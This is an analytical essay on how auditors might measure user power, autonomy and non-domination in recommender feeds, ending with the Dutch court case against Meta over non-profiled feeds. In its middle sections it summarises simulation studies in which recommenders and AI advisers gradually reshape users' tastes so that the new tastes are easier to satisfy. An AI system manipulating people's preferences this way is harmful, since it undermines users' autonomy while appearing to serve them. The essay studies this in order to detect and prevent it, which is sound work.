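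Assumptions about how often users make mistakes can change which design looks best. Heitzig and Potham consider a user who chooses among k buttons, each for a different goal. The right button has a weight of e^β in the user's choice, and each of the others has a weight of 1. The best number of buttons is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β = 3 and ζ = 2 this is 19, which gives 2.40 bits, while 100 buttons give only 1.51 because the user often presses the wrong one. Empowerment would always favour the 100 buttons. The best number falls to 6 if β is 2 and rises to 54 if β is 4. A platform that assumed its users were easily confused could therefore remove most of their options and report an increase in their power.

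Modelling mistakes also helps show when to ask users for confirmation. If users press the wrong one of two irreversible buttons 10% of the time and γ is 0.99, asking for confirmation once raises their capability for each choice from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking twice doesn't raise it further. Empowerment doesn't account for such mistakes, so it gives no reason to ask for confirmation.

The 2025 version also assumes that people expect the platform to take the worst action it has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to encourage binding promises, not because it is realistic. In the sponsored feed, such a user would expect A from every button. Someone who wanted C would therefore press at random and see it only a fifth of the time, and individual power would fall from 1.55 bits to 0.16 even though the feed itself had not changed.

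An auditor could replace much of this modelling with an experiment. The auditor would assign volunteers goals at random, such as finding a gardening video or a nearby job vacancy, and record how many succeed within ten minutes. The success rates estimate what real people can achieve, allowing for their mistakes and misunderstandings. Because the auditor assigns the goals, the test also covers goals that ordinary users have given up on, which would not appear in any log.

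## Autonomy as self-government, and wants the platform has shaped

A count of a user's options falls even when the user gives one up on purpose, as people often do. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) in which people could set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Although participants had no outside incentive to do so, 78% set binding limits and kept them through the final weeks of the experiment. Over 12 weeks, screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Most participants seem to have preferred being able to do less with their phones.

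The same thing can happen in the four-topic feed. Suppose topic A is celebrity gossip and topic C is a language course. A user of the obeying feed intends to see C every time, but in six rounds out of ten they press A on impulse. They then block topic A. Their empowerment drops from 2 bits to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, while the share of rounds in which they see C, as intended, rises from 40% to 100%. Empowerment would have dropped by the same amount if the platform had removed A without asking, although who removed the topic matters a great deal to anyone who thinks of autonomy as self-government.

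Individual power can reflect the gain if the auditor models the impulse. Suppose the user presses A in 60% of rounds, whichever topic they want. Their capability is then 1 for topic A and 0.4 for each of the others, the sum of squares is 1 + 3 × 0.16 = 1.48, and individual power is 0.57 bits. Blocking A raises it to 1.58 bits. But here the auditor has assumed that pressing A was a slip. The log records only how often the user pressed A, so the auditor could just as well conclude that the user likes gossip, and would have to ask them to find out.

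### Wanting to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do or have things, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. The user in the example wants gossip and also wants not to want it. Frankfurt's standard case is an addict who hates being addicted. The addict takes the drug because they want it but does not want that desire to govern what they do, so Frankfurt calls them a "passive bystander" to the forces that move them.

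In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Gerald Dworkin defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's wants and to accept them or try to change them in light of one's higher-order values. One of his examples was Odysseus, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Being tied up left Odysseus with almost no options, but it was his own decision.

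On this view, a person can also lose autonomy without losing any options. Someone with access to a million videos may spend every evening watching ones they wish they had not opened. A filter that hides most of the catalogue could help them. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that people with limited time and attention may find it easier to act on their own interests once a recommender has removed irrelevant options.

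Brown uses Frankfurt's distinction to explain authenticity, which he divides into acting on the desires one endorses and understanding what those desires are. He argues that current recommenders work against the first by design, because they learn from clicks and viewing time, which are poor evidence of what people endorse. But they can help with the second. For example, the BBC journalist Ellie House worked out for herself that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a playlist described as "sapphic".

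Such a suggestion can also mislead. In another of Brown's examples, a progressive Muslim woman sees posts aimed at conservative Muslims, concludes that she must be behaving like one, and starts to avoid her relatives. The recommender may actually have shown her the posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain in what respect they treat two users as similar. He also sees a conflict between control and discovery, since a user with complete control over a feed might learn less about themselves from it. House, for example, would probably never have asked for the playlist that made her think.

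Varshney's two conditions for autonomy, *liberty* (freedom from controlling influences) and *agency* (the capacity for intentional action), come from Beauchamp and Childress's textbook on biomedical ethics. In medicine, respecting autonomy also involves a duty to give patients the information they need to decide. Varshney argues that recommenders take away liberty by influencing users, and often agency too, because users rarely give informed consent and usually have to accept a service's terms or go without it. The argument about liberty moves too quickly from influence to control, since a friend who recommends a film also influences what people watch. Bonicalzi and colleagues leave open whether recommenders are a form of soft power or just the online equivalent of word of mouth.

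Endorsement is also a flawed test of autonomy. Bonicalzi and colleagues note that it may count a contented addict as autonomous, or someone manipulated so thoroughly that they endorse the result. In a rival group of theories, autonomy depends on whether a person can recognise good reasons and act on them. These theories deal better with manipulation, but they have trouble giving a non-arbitrary explanation of why some causes of a person's wants undermine autonomy and others, such as an ordinary upbringing, do not. Bonicalzi and colleagues add that both approaches look mainly at what goes on inside the person and neglect their actual opportunities. This lends some support to counting options, since someone who endorses all their desires but can act on none of them is hardly governing their own life.

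### Measuring endorsement and regret

An auditor who accepts this view would need evidence from users as well as from the feed. The simplest measure is an endorsement rate, the share of items shown that users later say they are glad to have been shown. A regret rate would be the share of viewing time that users wish they had spent differently. The auditor could also ask users about their long-term aims in advance and compare these with their later choices. In the example above, the user aims for C in every round but gets it in 40% of rounds before the block, a gap of 60 percentage points. After the block, the gap is zero.

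Varshney proposes using an existing questionnaire, the Index of Autonomous Functioning. Its three parts measure how far people's actions fit their values, how much interest they take in their own experience, and how well they resist outside control. Other researchers have used it to assess technologies for older people by averaging scores over many users. Varshney's position paper does not test the index on a recommender. Because the index measures a fairly general trait, a platform could score well just by attracting independent-minded people. An auditor would have to randomly assign people to different versions of a feed and see whether their scores diverged.

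Research on chatbots has gone further in asking people about their aims. *AI and Agency* (Iyer, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes long-term preferences people state from immediate desires they often regret. It reports two studies with a nationally representative sample of American users of generative AI. The first asked what people wanted to use AI for and where it had made them more capable. Respondents mostly named practical purposes, such as completing tasks, finding information and learning, and less often social or emotional benefits. In the second, people who felt more able to shape a chatbot's output also felt more in control of the experience and reported larger gains in capability. This is a correlation between self-reports, so generally confident people may have given higher answers to all the questions.

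*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an ethnographic study of 51 people who used chatbots daily, concludes that feeling in control affects how people use these tools. But *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) reviews evidence from psychology and neuroscience that people can feel in control of events they do not cause. A user of the random feed who happens to get the requested topic several times in a row might well report having control, so surveys cannot replace tests of what the buttons do.

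### Wants that adjust to what is on offer

Surveys have a second weakness, which economists and philosophers call *adaptive preferences*. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's wants have adjusted to his options without his noticing. Elster contrasted this with deliberately changing one's wants, for example by learning to enjoy exercise. Writing about poverty, Sen similarly argued that people who have been deprived for a long time may come to want very little, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of how well they are doing.

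This was originally an argument for looking at options. Users of the narrowed feed who no longer want topics C and D may even endorse their remaining wants on reflection. A survey would then show no problem, but empowerment would still be 1 bit instead of 2.

The reverse case is much harder for every counting measure. Suppose a user of the obeying feed starts out caring equally about all four topics. All the buttons keep working, but the platform presents topic A so skilfully that after a year the user cares about nothing else. Reachability, empowerment and individual power are the same as before, so they don't register the change. The user also gets what they want in every round and may endorse wanting it.

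### A model of drifting interests

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* by Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) models how such a change could come about. They represent a user's interest in each item as a number, μ, which is positive if the user likes the item and negative if not. Showing the item can change this number. They call an interest *degenerate* if it eventually moves arbitrarily far from where it started.

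In their simplest version, each showing changes interest μ to (1 + k)μ + b. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k. If k is above 0, interest normally grows without limit. With k = 0.1 and b = 0, for example, an interest of 1 grows to 2.6 after ten showings and 117 after fifty. A version with randomness behaves similarly. If strong interest tends to grow with each showing and strong dislike tends to deepen, interest in an item that the system keeps showing will end up at one extreme or the other.

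Jiang and colleagues simulated 5,000 rounds of recommendations, showing five of 100 items in each round. A user clicks an item with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), where μ is the user's interest in that item. A click adds δ to μ, and not clicking subtracts δ. Each item has its own δ, chosen at random between −0.01 and 0.01. For an item with δ = 0.01 and an initial interest of 1, the probability of a click starts at 73%. After about 280 showings, interest will typically have reached 3 and the probability of a click 95%.

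They compared five ways of choosing what to show. One chose at random. An "oracle" knew the user's interests exactly and showed the five items that interested them most, and an "optimal oracle" showed the five items with the largest δ. The other two were standard learning methods. UCB tries every new item first, then favours items with high or uncertain click rates. Thompson sampling guesses a plausible click rate for each item and shows the items with the highest guesses. Under every method except random choice, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to about five items. The optimal oracle changed interests fastest, followed by the oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and random choice.

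More accurate knowledge of the user therefore sped up the drift, because the system kept showing items that the user already liked. Adding a little noise to the oracle made the drift even faster, because the system sometimes happened to show items with a larger δ, but adding more noise slowed it down. The most effective remedy was to keep adding new items, so that the system showed each one only a limited number of times. When the pool grew from 100 items to 600 over 10,000 rounds, interests stopped drifting under random choice and almost stopped under UCB. Thompson sampling needed a pool of about 50,000 items, and the two oracles caused drift at every rate of growth.

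In the simulation, interest must run to an extreme only for items with a positive δ, though Jiang and colleagues say it must for every item. If δ is negative, a click makes the user less interested, as when someone has had enough of a song, so interest keeps returning towards zero. More importantly, Jiang and colleagues assume the drift instead of observing it. Their results show which designs would speed it up or slow it down if people's interests worked this way. They acknowledge that nobody can observe interests directly, so a test on real users would need a good substitute.

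### How a small nudge can outweigh large random changes

Mitelut and colleagues focus on AI systems that recommend actions to people, and their definition of agency resembles individual power. They assign a value to each goal that would promote a person's well-being, based on how good the goal is and how able the person is to achieve it, and define agency as the sum of these values. To stop a large gain in one goal from compensating for the loss of others, they multiply the value of any goal that has become less valuable or less attainable by a penalty factor, ζ. This doesn't work for complete losses, because a goal that the person can no longer achieve at all presumably has a value of 0, which the penalty leaves unchanged.

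Their simulations involve a person who repeatedly chooses among four actions with the same average reward. In the first, the rewards are 1, 4, 10 and 100, with probabilities of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1%. The person chooses at random, and an AI only watches and estimates which action is best. Over ten runs of 10,000 choices each, the AI ranked the four actions first an average of 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, although all four were equally good.

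In the next simulation, the value the person placed on each action also changed at random. Without an AI, the person still chose all four about equally often. Mitelut and colleagues then added an AI that recommended whichever action it estimated the person valued most and slightly raised the value of that action. Each nudge was only 1/200 the size of the random influence, but over 10,000 steps one action came to dominate.

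So small an influence can matter if it always pushes in the same direction, because random changes mostly cancel out. If a value moves up or down by 1 at random in each step, after 10,000 steps it will typically be about 100 from where it started. A nudge of 0.005 per step in one direction adds up to 50 over the same 10,000 steps. Once the AI settles on a favourite action, its influence is therefore comparable to that of much larger random changes, and the more the person comes to value that action, the more firmly the AI recommends it.

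Mitelut and colleagues also tried an AI that knew only the person's initial values and never updated them, which reduced the effect but did not prevent it. A hard limit on how far the AI could lower the value of any option did preserve the person's range of choices, a result they call trivial. The simulated person cannot get bored or become suspicious of the advice, so the real effect could be much weaker.

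The paper describes the outcome as a loss of options, but the person can still choose any of the four actions, so empowerment would remain log₂ 4 = 2 bits throughout. In the terminology used here, the person's wants have changed. The sum that Mitelut and colleagues propose could reflect this change only if it used the person's own valuations, and it would then also fall whenever someone lost interest in a hobby for ordinary reasons.

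### Estimating a feed's effect on wants before release

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that platforms predict how a new recommender would change people's wants before they release it. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a model on past logs to infer a user's current preferences from what the system showed them and what they chose. This requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.
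2. Use the model to simulate how the same users would choose, and how their preferences would change, under the new recommender.
3. Compare the result with changes that the designers regard as safe. If the difference is large, investigate further or train the recommender to avoid it.

The comparison treats both preferences and items as directions. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's taste, so it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose a recommender shifts a user's taste from 130° to 270° and then shows an item at 270°. The item's value is 1 under the new taste but cos 140° ≈ −0.77 under the old one.

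Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users whose tastes began near 130°. They modified an economic model in which people gradually adopt tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy, a process that closely resembles adaptive preferences. They also made users more predictable in two areas of taste, so that a recommender could increase engagement by shifting users' tastes towards those areas. One recommender maximised immediate engagement, and another learned to maximise it over the longer term. They then trained a version of each that was also rewarded for items that suited the users' original tastes, or the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

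| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Short-term recommender | Long-term recommender | Short-term, with safeguards | Long-term, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes as the recommender has shaped them | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender scored best by the users' current tastes and worst by the other two standards. It had moved users' tastes far from where they began and then satisfied the new ones. The short-term recommender did the same to a lesser extent, even though it did not plan ahead. The safeguards largely prevented this, but they lowered the long-term recommender's score from 7.49 to 5.28, or by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss of engagement as slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily.

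These figures use the simulated users' true tastes. A real platform would have only its model's estimates, which were too favourable to the ordinary long-term recommender. They put its value at 1.28 by original tastes and 2.05 by tastes under a random feed, when both true values were negative. The model still correctly ranked the version with safeguards higher. Carroll and colleagues also chose conditions in which manipulation would be rewarded, so the experiment shows that their method can detect manipulation, not how often it occurs.

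Research on such models has continued. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024) cites the work by Jiang and colleagues alongside a later study by Kalimeris and colleagues on how recommenders amplify preferences. Standard evaluations, at least for language models, have changed more slowly. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that most evaluation metrics still treat preferences as fixed, even though people's goals can change considerably over months of use.

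### Which wants to measure against

The table above shows that judging the same feed against different wants can reverse the verdict. Users' current wants are the easiest standard to use, because the platform can ask users what they want or watch what they click. But this standard rewards a platform for changing people into customers who are easier to please.

Users' original wants are free of the platform's influence if they were recorded early enough, but people also have good reasons to change what they want. A newcomer to jazz may dislike it for weeks before beginning to hear what others enjoy in it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of aspiration, in which a person works towards something whose value they do not yet fully understand. Original wants are a poor standard for such a person, because the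 effort is meant to change them. Carroll and colleagues also warn against a system that tries to keep people's preferences static.

The third possibility is what users would want without the platform. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare users with people who could see all the available content and had full control over how their own preferences developed. No such people exist, so the researchers use a random feed. A random feed removes the recommender's choices but still shapes people's tastes through the contents of the catalogue. If 80% of the videos are about topic A, it will show mostly topic A. In the simulation, random recommendations also shifted users' tastes, in the opposite direction from the ordinary recommenders.

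*The Illusion of Opting* notes that teachers, families, markets and stories always shape what people aspire to, so a life without the platform would not be free of influence either. It is probably more useful to ask how a person's wants changed. An auditor could show users how their viewing has changed over a year and which recommendations led to the change, then ask whether they are happy with it. This would give some weight to past wants without treating them as the correct ones. It would not catch manipulation so effective that people still approve after hearing how it worked. The explanation would also have to be accurate, which Brown says is difficult with complex models.

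### What a count of goals can absorb

Defenders of counting can reply that their measures were not meant to depend on what people currently want. Individual power covers many possible goals, including ones the user doesn't have. If a platform has led someone to care only about topic A, the count still measures whether they could get B, C and D if their interests changed. It also gives the platform no reason to manipulate users, because changing what they want doesn't raise the count, though it can raise a satisfaction score.

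The reply works as long as the list of goals is independent of the platform and the user could realistically return to the other goals. It is weaker if the auditor bases the list, or its weights, on wants that the platform has already shaped, or if losing interest in a subject makes people forget how to pursue it. Someone who no longer remembers the names of any gardening programmes may be unable to find one, even though the search box works as before. Testing volunteers who are asked to find a gardening video would not reveal this problem unless they were long-term users of the feed.

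The remaining case is a user who could easily get topic C but will never again want to. Their capability is intact, because it describes what would happen if they pursued C, but the platform has ensured that they won't. One response is to add goals about the user's own wants. Suppose the list for the obeying feed contains two goals for each of the four topics, seeing it and still caring about it in a year. If the user can attain all eight goals, their individual power is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the feed makes them lose interest in B, C and D whatever they do, only five goals remain attainable, and their power falls to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits even though every button still works.

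This extended count would require much more than a table of button presses. The auditor would have to randomly assign people to different platform policies and ask them over many months what they cared about. Even then, someone who reports less interest in gardening may have wanted to move on to something else, so the auditor would also have to ask which interests they had hoped to keep.

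## Counting only what the platform cannot take away

The obeying feed scores 2 bits of empowerment, but only because the platform currently lets the buttons work. If the platform's engineers can replace it overnight with the random feed, users can't ensure that they keep the options they have now. Most of the measures so far score only the rule in force on the day of the audit. The exception is the 2025 version of individual power, in which people expect the worst action that the platform has not ruled out. A stricter measure counts only guaranteed options, which no change of rule can take away.

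### Dependence without interference

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to prefer the stricter count. He defines freedom, most fully in *Republicanism* (1997), as *non-domination*. *Domination* is the power to interfere in another person's choices without having to answer to that person, and people are free when nobody has that power over them, whether or not anyone uses it. A slave with a kind master who never interferes is still dominated, because the master could interfere at any moment with impunity, so the slave acts only with the master's permission. Pettit objects that the familiar view, on which people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices, would count this slave as free.

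Interference can also occur without domination. Suppose the user who blocked celebrity gossip in the earlier example had also told the platform to refuse, for a month, any request to lift the block. The platform would then be closing off an option, but on terms the user set, so the user would not be subject to anyone else's will.

Dependence can affect people even if the platform never uses its power, and a log of what they saw would not reveal the effect. Someone who has spent five years choosing which accounts to follow has a list that is useful only while the platform keeps showing those accounts. They may put up with more advertising than they otherwise would, or put less work into the list because they can't be sure of keeping it.

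### The best a user can secure

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, turns Pettit's idea into a formula. The paper concerns a person who receives advice from an AI system, but the definition also fits a feed if the platform's choices take the place of the advice. The user's *guaranteed value* is

W_u(x) = max over π of min over σ of V_u(x; π, σ).

Here x is the current state, π is the user's strategy, σ is the platform's strategy, and u is a way of valuing outcomes. V_u is the expected value of future outcomes under u, discounted for delay. The minimum over σ is the value the user gets from π if the platform responds in the way that is worst for the user. The maximum over π is the highest value the user can guarantee by choosing a strategy.

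Oberman defines a person's power as the collection of these values, one for every possible u. One situation gives at least as much power as another only if its guaranteed value is at least as high for every u. This avoids the dispute over which goals to list and how to weight them, but it leaves many pairs of situations unranked. For example, it does not rank a platform that guarantees only topic A against one that guarantees only topic C.

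Oberman also proves that this guaranteed power falls or stays the same as people follow advice more, provided the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done anyway.

### Before and after the platform's move

What a user can secure depends on the order of moves. The theory of *game forms* deals with this. A game form lists each party's possible actions and the outcome of each combination, but not anyone's preferences. Someone is *alpha-effective* for an outcome if they have a single strategy that brings it about whatever the others do, so they can secure it without knowing the others' choices. They are *beta-effective* if, for every strategy the others might choose, they have some reply that brings it about, so they can secure it once they know those choices. Anyone who is alpha-effective for an outcome is also beta-effective for it, because they can use the same strategy whatever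 they learn, but the reverse may not hold.

In the four-topic feed, the user chooses a button and the platform chooses the rule that connects buttons to topics. If the platform may change the rule at will, it can respond to a user who wants C by showing A whatever they press. The user's chance of seeing C is then 0, even if the platform announces the rule in advance. The platform can block any other topic in the same way, so the user cannot guarantee seeing any of them.

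Now suppose the platform may only relabel the buttons, so that each topic stays behind exactly one of them. A user who knows the labels can get any topic with certainty, but one who doesn't might press the wrong button every time. Pressing each of the four buttons with equal probability guarantees this user a 1/4 chance of seeing C, since exactly one button leads to it. No other plan guarantees more. The four probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 1/4 or less, and the platform could put C behind that button. Someone who presses one button 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time is guaranteed only a 10% chance.

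| What the platform may do | Guaranteed chance of C, rule unknown | Guaranteed chance of C, rule known |
|---|---|---|
| Change the rule at will | 0 | 0 |
| Relabel the buttons | 0.25 | 1 |
| Override the user in up to one round in five | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Nothing, because it must keep the obeying feed | 1 | 1 |

The table also shows that disclosing the rule raises the guarantee from 0.25 to 1 if the platform can only relabel the buttons, but doesn't raise it if the platform can do anything.

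A platform's promise to keep its rule fixed for a while can be worth almost as much as disclosing the rule. If the platform relabels the buttons once and then has to keep them that way, a user who tries each one in turn is certain to find C within four rounds. If it may relabel them every round, a user who presses at random has only a 1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68% chance of seeing C at least once in four rounds.

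The guarantee depends on what the platform is allowed to do, which may be much more than it does now. In the sponsored feed, a user who presses A currently sees A every time. But if the only rule is that the platform may override no more than one round in five, it could sell those rounds to the makers of topic B instead. The guaranteed chance of seeing A is therefore 0.8, the same as for the other topics.

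### Can anyone be free in this sense?

Some critics argue that nobody could ever meet Pettit's standard. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that somebody can always interfere with impunity, because protection against domination depends on other people. If the law restrains a master, officials could stop enforcing it, and enough citizens acting together could get rid of the law and the officials. Frank Lovett and Pettit replied that people who could band together do not yet have power over anyone. They would first have to organise, which is difficult, whereas a master only has to change their mind.

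The worst-case formula has a similar problem. If the platform's possible responses include closing down, every user's guaranteed value is 0 on every platform, and the measure is useless. The reply to Simpson suggests including only what the platform can do by its own decision. An auditor would then have to state what prevents each excluded response. Terms of service that the platform can rewrite are weak support for a guarantee. A statute is stronger, because the platform would have to persuade a legislature to repeal it.

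Other critics, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, hold that the probability of interference is what matters. Suppose two platforms run the obeying feed and neither has made any promises. The first has a 1% chance each month of abandoning the feed, and the second has a 20% chance. The feed then has about an 89% chance of surviving a year on the first platform and a 7% chance on the second. The guaranteed value is 0 on both, so it doesn't reflect a difference that a user choosing between them would want to know about.

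Pettit answers that the probability of interference can depend on how people behave towards those in power. If a low probability were enough for freedom, a slave could become freer by flattering the master. Carter and Kramer reply that an ordinary count of options already reflects this loss, because the slave can no longer both do as they like and speak their mind. An auditor could apply this to a feed by also counting combined goals, such as seeing topic C while skipping every advertisement. If the platform shows C only to people who watch the advertisements, users cannot do both, and the count falls.

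This reply seems good when the platform demands something in return. It does not settle the case of a platform that demands nothing but could change its policy, where the two sides disagree about whether the user lacks anything. A practical reason not to rely on probabilities alone is that they come from a platform's past behaviour, which may be a poor guide after a change of owner or a bad financial year. An auditor can report both the current value and the guaranteed value without first deciding how much the difference should count, if at all.

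### What European law requires

A permission becomes a guarantee when the platform binds itself to it or a law does. The European Union's Digital Services Act creates some guarantees of this kind for recommenders. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. Where a platform offers several ways of ordering content, Article 27(3) requires it to let users switch between them directly and easily in the section where the ordering takes place. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option in each recommender that is not based on *profiling*. Profiling roughly means using personal data automatically to assess or predict things about someone, such as their interests. Article 25 prohibits dark patterns, interface designs that mislead users or wear them down.

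Article 38 requires a non-profiled option but does not specify what form it must take. The random feed would qualify because it uses no information about the user. A feed that showed topic A to everyone would also qualify, so Article 38 alone leaves the guaranteed chance of seeing C at 0. A chronological feed of followed accounts is much more useful, because someone who follows a gardening account can expect to find its posts there, but Article 38 does not require one.

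Article 27(3) also does not specify how long a user's choice must last, as Fabbri (2026) notes in the doctoral dissertation *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act*. This became the central question when the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom (2025) sued Meta over the feeds on Facebook and Instagram. Users who chose a non-profiled feed got the profiled one back when they reopened the app or moved to another section.

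### The Amsterdam ruling

On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta's Irish subsidiary. In the judgment, quoted in Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* (2026), the court rejected the idea that users who move between sections are deliberately choosing to return to profiling. It found that making people choose repeatedly "leads to choice fatigue and an infringement of users' autonomy". According to Golunova's (2025) case note for the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court classified the automatic reset to profiling as a dark pattern under Article 25.

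According to CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose and keep*, the court also checked how easily users could find the switch on each screen. Instagram's home screen passed on iPhones and the web, where users could switch directly from "For You" to another feed, but failed on Android, where Instagram hid the switch. Facebook's home screen failed because users had to go through a menu to find the chronological feeds. Facebook's Reels section, which shows short videos, had no non-profiled feed, and the court did not accept a search page as a substitute.

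The court gave Meta two weeks to make users' choices last and to put the switch on the screens that had failed. The penalty for disobeying was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. It refused to require labels marking feeds as "profiled", or extra pop-ups and disclosures about how the feeds work.

How much users control can depend heavily on whether their choice lasts. Suppose an app shows someone four items per visit. They can switch to the obeying feed, but the platform chooses one item before they do. If the choice lasts, they lose control of only one item in total. If it resets at every visit, they lose one item in four, so they control at most 75% of what they see. If they also remember to switch only half the time, they control 37.5%. The number of options on the screen is the same in all three cases.

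### From the ruling to a working switch

The Dutch parliamentary election on 29 October 2025 had made the case more urgent, but the order was not in force when people voted. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had suspended enforcement on 28 October until the end of the year, according to its *Judgment of the multi-member civil chamber of 10 March 2026* (2026). Meta had told the district court that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. It introduced them on 6 January 2026, about three months after that court's ruling, but kept around 4% of users on the old interface until at least mid-March.

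In the appeal decided in March, Meta stopped contesting the finding that it broke the law, though it said it still disagreed and would argue the point in full proceedings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders but rejected a further complaint that the small downward arrow that opens Instagram's menu of feeds was too obscure. The court did not rule on whether users lose important functions when they choose the non-profiled feed, because Bits of Freedom had raised that complaint without attaching a claim to it. This leaves a gap in the guarantee, since a platform could keep an option available while making it unpleasant to use.

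The court also doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, though Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach the new maximum after 100 days of disobedience instead of 50, and would then owe nothing more under this order if it kept disobeying. A capped penalty is therefore closer to a price than to a physical barrier, and it works only if the platform would rather comply than pay. Carter and Kramer could say that such an order only makes interference less likely. Pettit's defenders could answer that it also gives users' representatives a way to challenge the platform, which they don't have when they depend on its goodwill.

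In *Ineffective by design*, Fabbri reports that Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will examine only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. A win for Meta might bring back the feeds that the rest of the EU has. In August 2026 Bits of Freedom, which brought the case, wrote in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) that Meta now seemed to be complying with every order. The two sides were still discussing whether it had complied in time.

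According to the same post, checking took months because Meta introduced the changes in stages and often showed different groups of users different versions of the same screen. When testers saw the old interface, they could not easily tell whether they had found an experiment, a bug or a refusal to comply. Anyone who wants to count an option as guaranteed faces the same difficulty, because a test on one account shows little about what other people can do.

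### Guarantees outside the Netherlands

The orders cover only Dutch users. A Meta spokesperson quoted in CNA's *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* said the company was confident it complied with the Act. The Dutch government told the lower house of parliament that the court had interpreted existing European rules rather than creating a stricter national standard. If so, users in other member states already have the same legal right, but they still depend on a regulator or another court to enforce it. According to Fabbri, the European Commission had issued no official interpretation of Article 27(3) by July 2026.

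In September 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, issued *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). The guidelines advise platforms to present the options equally, to avoid nudging users towards profiling and to honour their choices. They add that a platform should not keep collecting and processing data to profile a user while the non-profiled option is on. Otherwise, the platform could keep updating the profile in the background and use it as soon as the user switched back.

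Controls within a profiled feed are harder to turn into guarantees because the platform decides how much they count. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* concerns a feed that keeps recommending similar content. Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful 'rabbit hole' recommendations* reports that the Commission preliminarily found that the "not interested" button was not effective enough and that viewing time outweighed users' stated wishes to see less of something. Possible remedies include giving those wishes more weight or no longer using viewing time to recommend content. If the Commission confirms its findings, TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

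### Leaving for another service

Users can also leave, so their guaranteed value is at least what another service offers them, minus what they would lose by moving. Suppose a rival service is worth 0.9 to a user, on a scale where the obeying feed is worth 1, but moving would lose them contacts and recommendations worth 0.6. Even if their present platform guarantees nothing, they can secure 0.3 by leaving. Reducing the loss from moving to 0.2 would raise this to 0.7, even if the user never left and the present platform never changed.

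Data portability is one way to make leaving a platform easier. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, in many cases, to receive the personal data they have provided to a service in a machine-readable format and transfer it to another service. The Digital Markets Act also requires the largest platforms to provide continuous, real-time access to such data. A list of past ratings could help a new recommender learn someone's tastes quickly. Portability does much less for a person who uses a platform because their friends are there, because transferring data does not bring those friends to the new service.

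Some social networks are designed to make leaving easier. Mastodon runs on many independent servers, and users can keep their followers when they move between them. Bluesky lets users choose feeds built by other people. *The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological* (Hof, 2026) reports that a German court named both as networks that could keep the legal protection for services hosting other people's posts. Hof thinks the court misunderstood Bluesky's feeds but finds the court's reasoning about user control promising. Such protection would reward platforms for giving users control without requiring them to.

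A strict worst-case calculation assigns little value to the option of leaving if the rival can also change its rules at will, because both services might act against the user's interests at once. Lovett and Pettit's reply to Simpson applies here too. Several independent services that could each fail a user do not have the power of a single master unless they coordinate. A user who can switch easily between them therefore depends less on any one company's will, although none of them guarantees access to a particular topic.

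## How to score what the platform decides

When a user of the sponsored feed presses B, the platform shows A instead one time in five. So even when the user sees B, the press alone was not enough to produce that outcome. The measures described so far differ mainly in how much of such an outcome they credit to the user.

### Five rules

Let a be the user's action, b the platform's action and s the outcome. An auditor can deal with b in five ways:

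1. *Averaging.* Weight each platform action by its probability π(b) under the present policy, which gives p(s | a) = Σ π(b) P(s | a, b). Empowerment and individual power usually start from this table.
2. *Best action.* Take the same table and find the highest probability that any user action gives to each outcome, max over a of p(s | a). This is reachability.
3. *Gain.* Compare that highest probability with the probability that the outcome would have had anyway. Lift does this by division.
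4. *Guarantee.* Count only the probability that the user can secure when the platform makes the worst choice open to it.
5. *Two numbers.* Report the user's influence and the platform's influence side by side.

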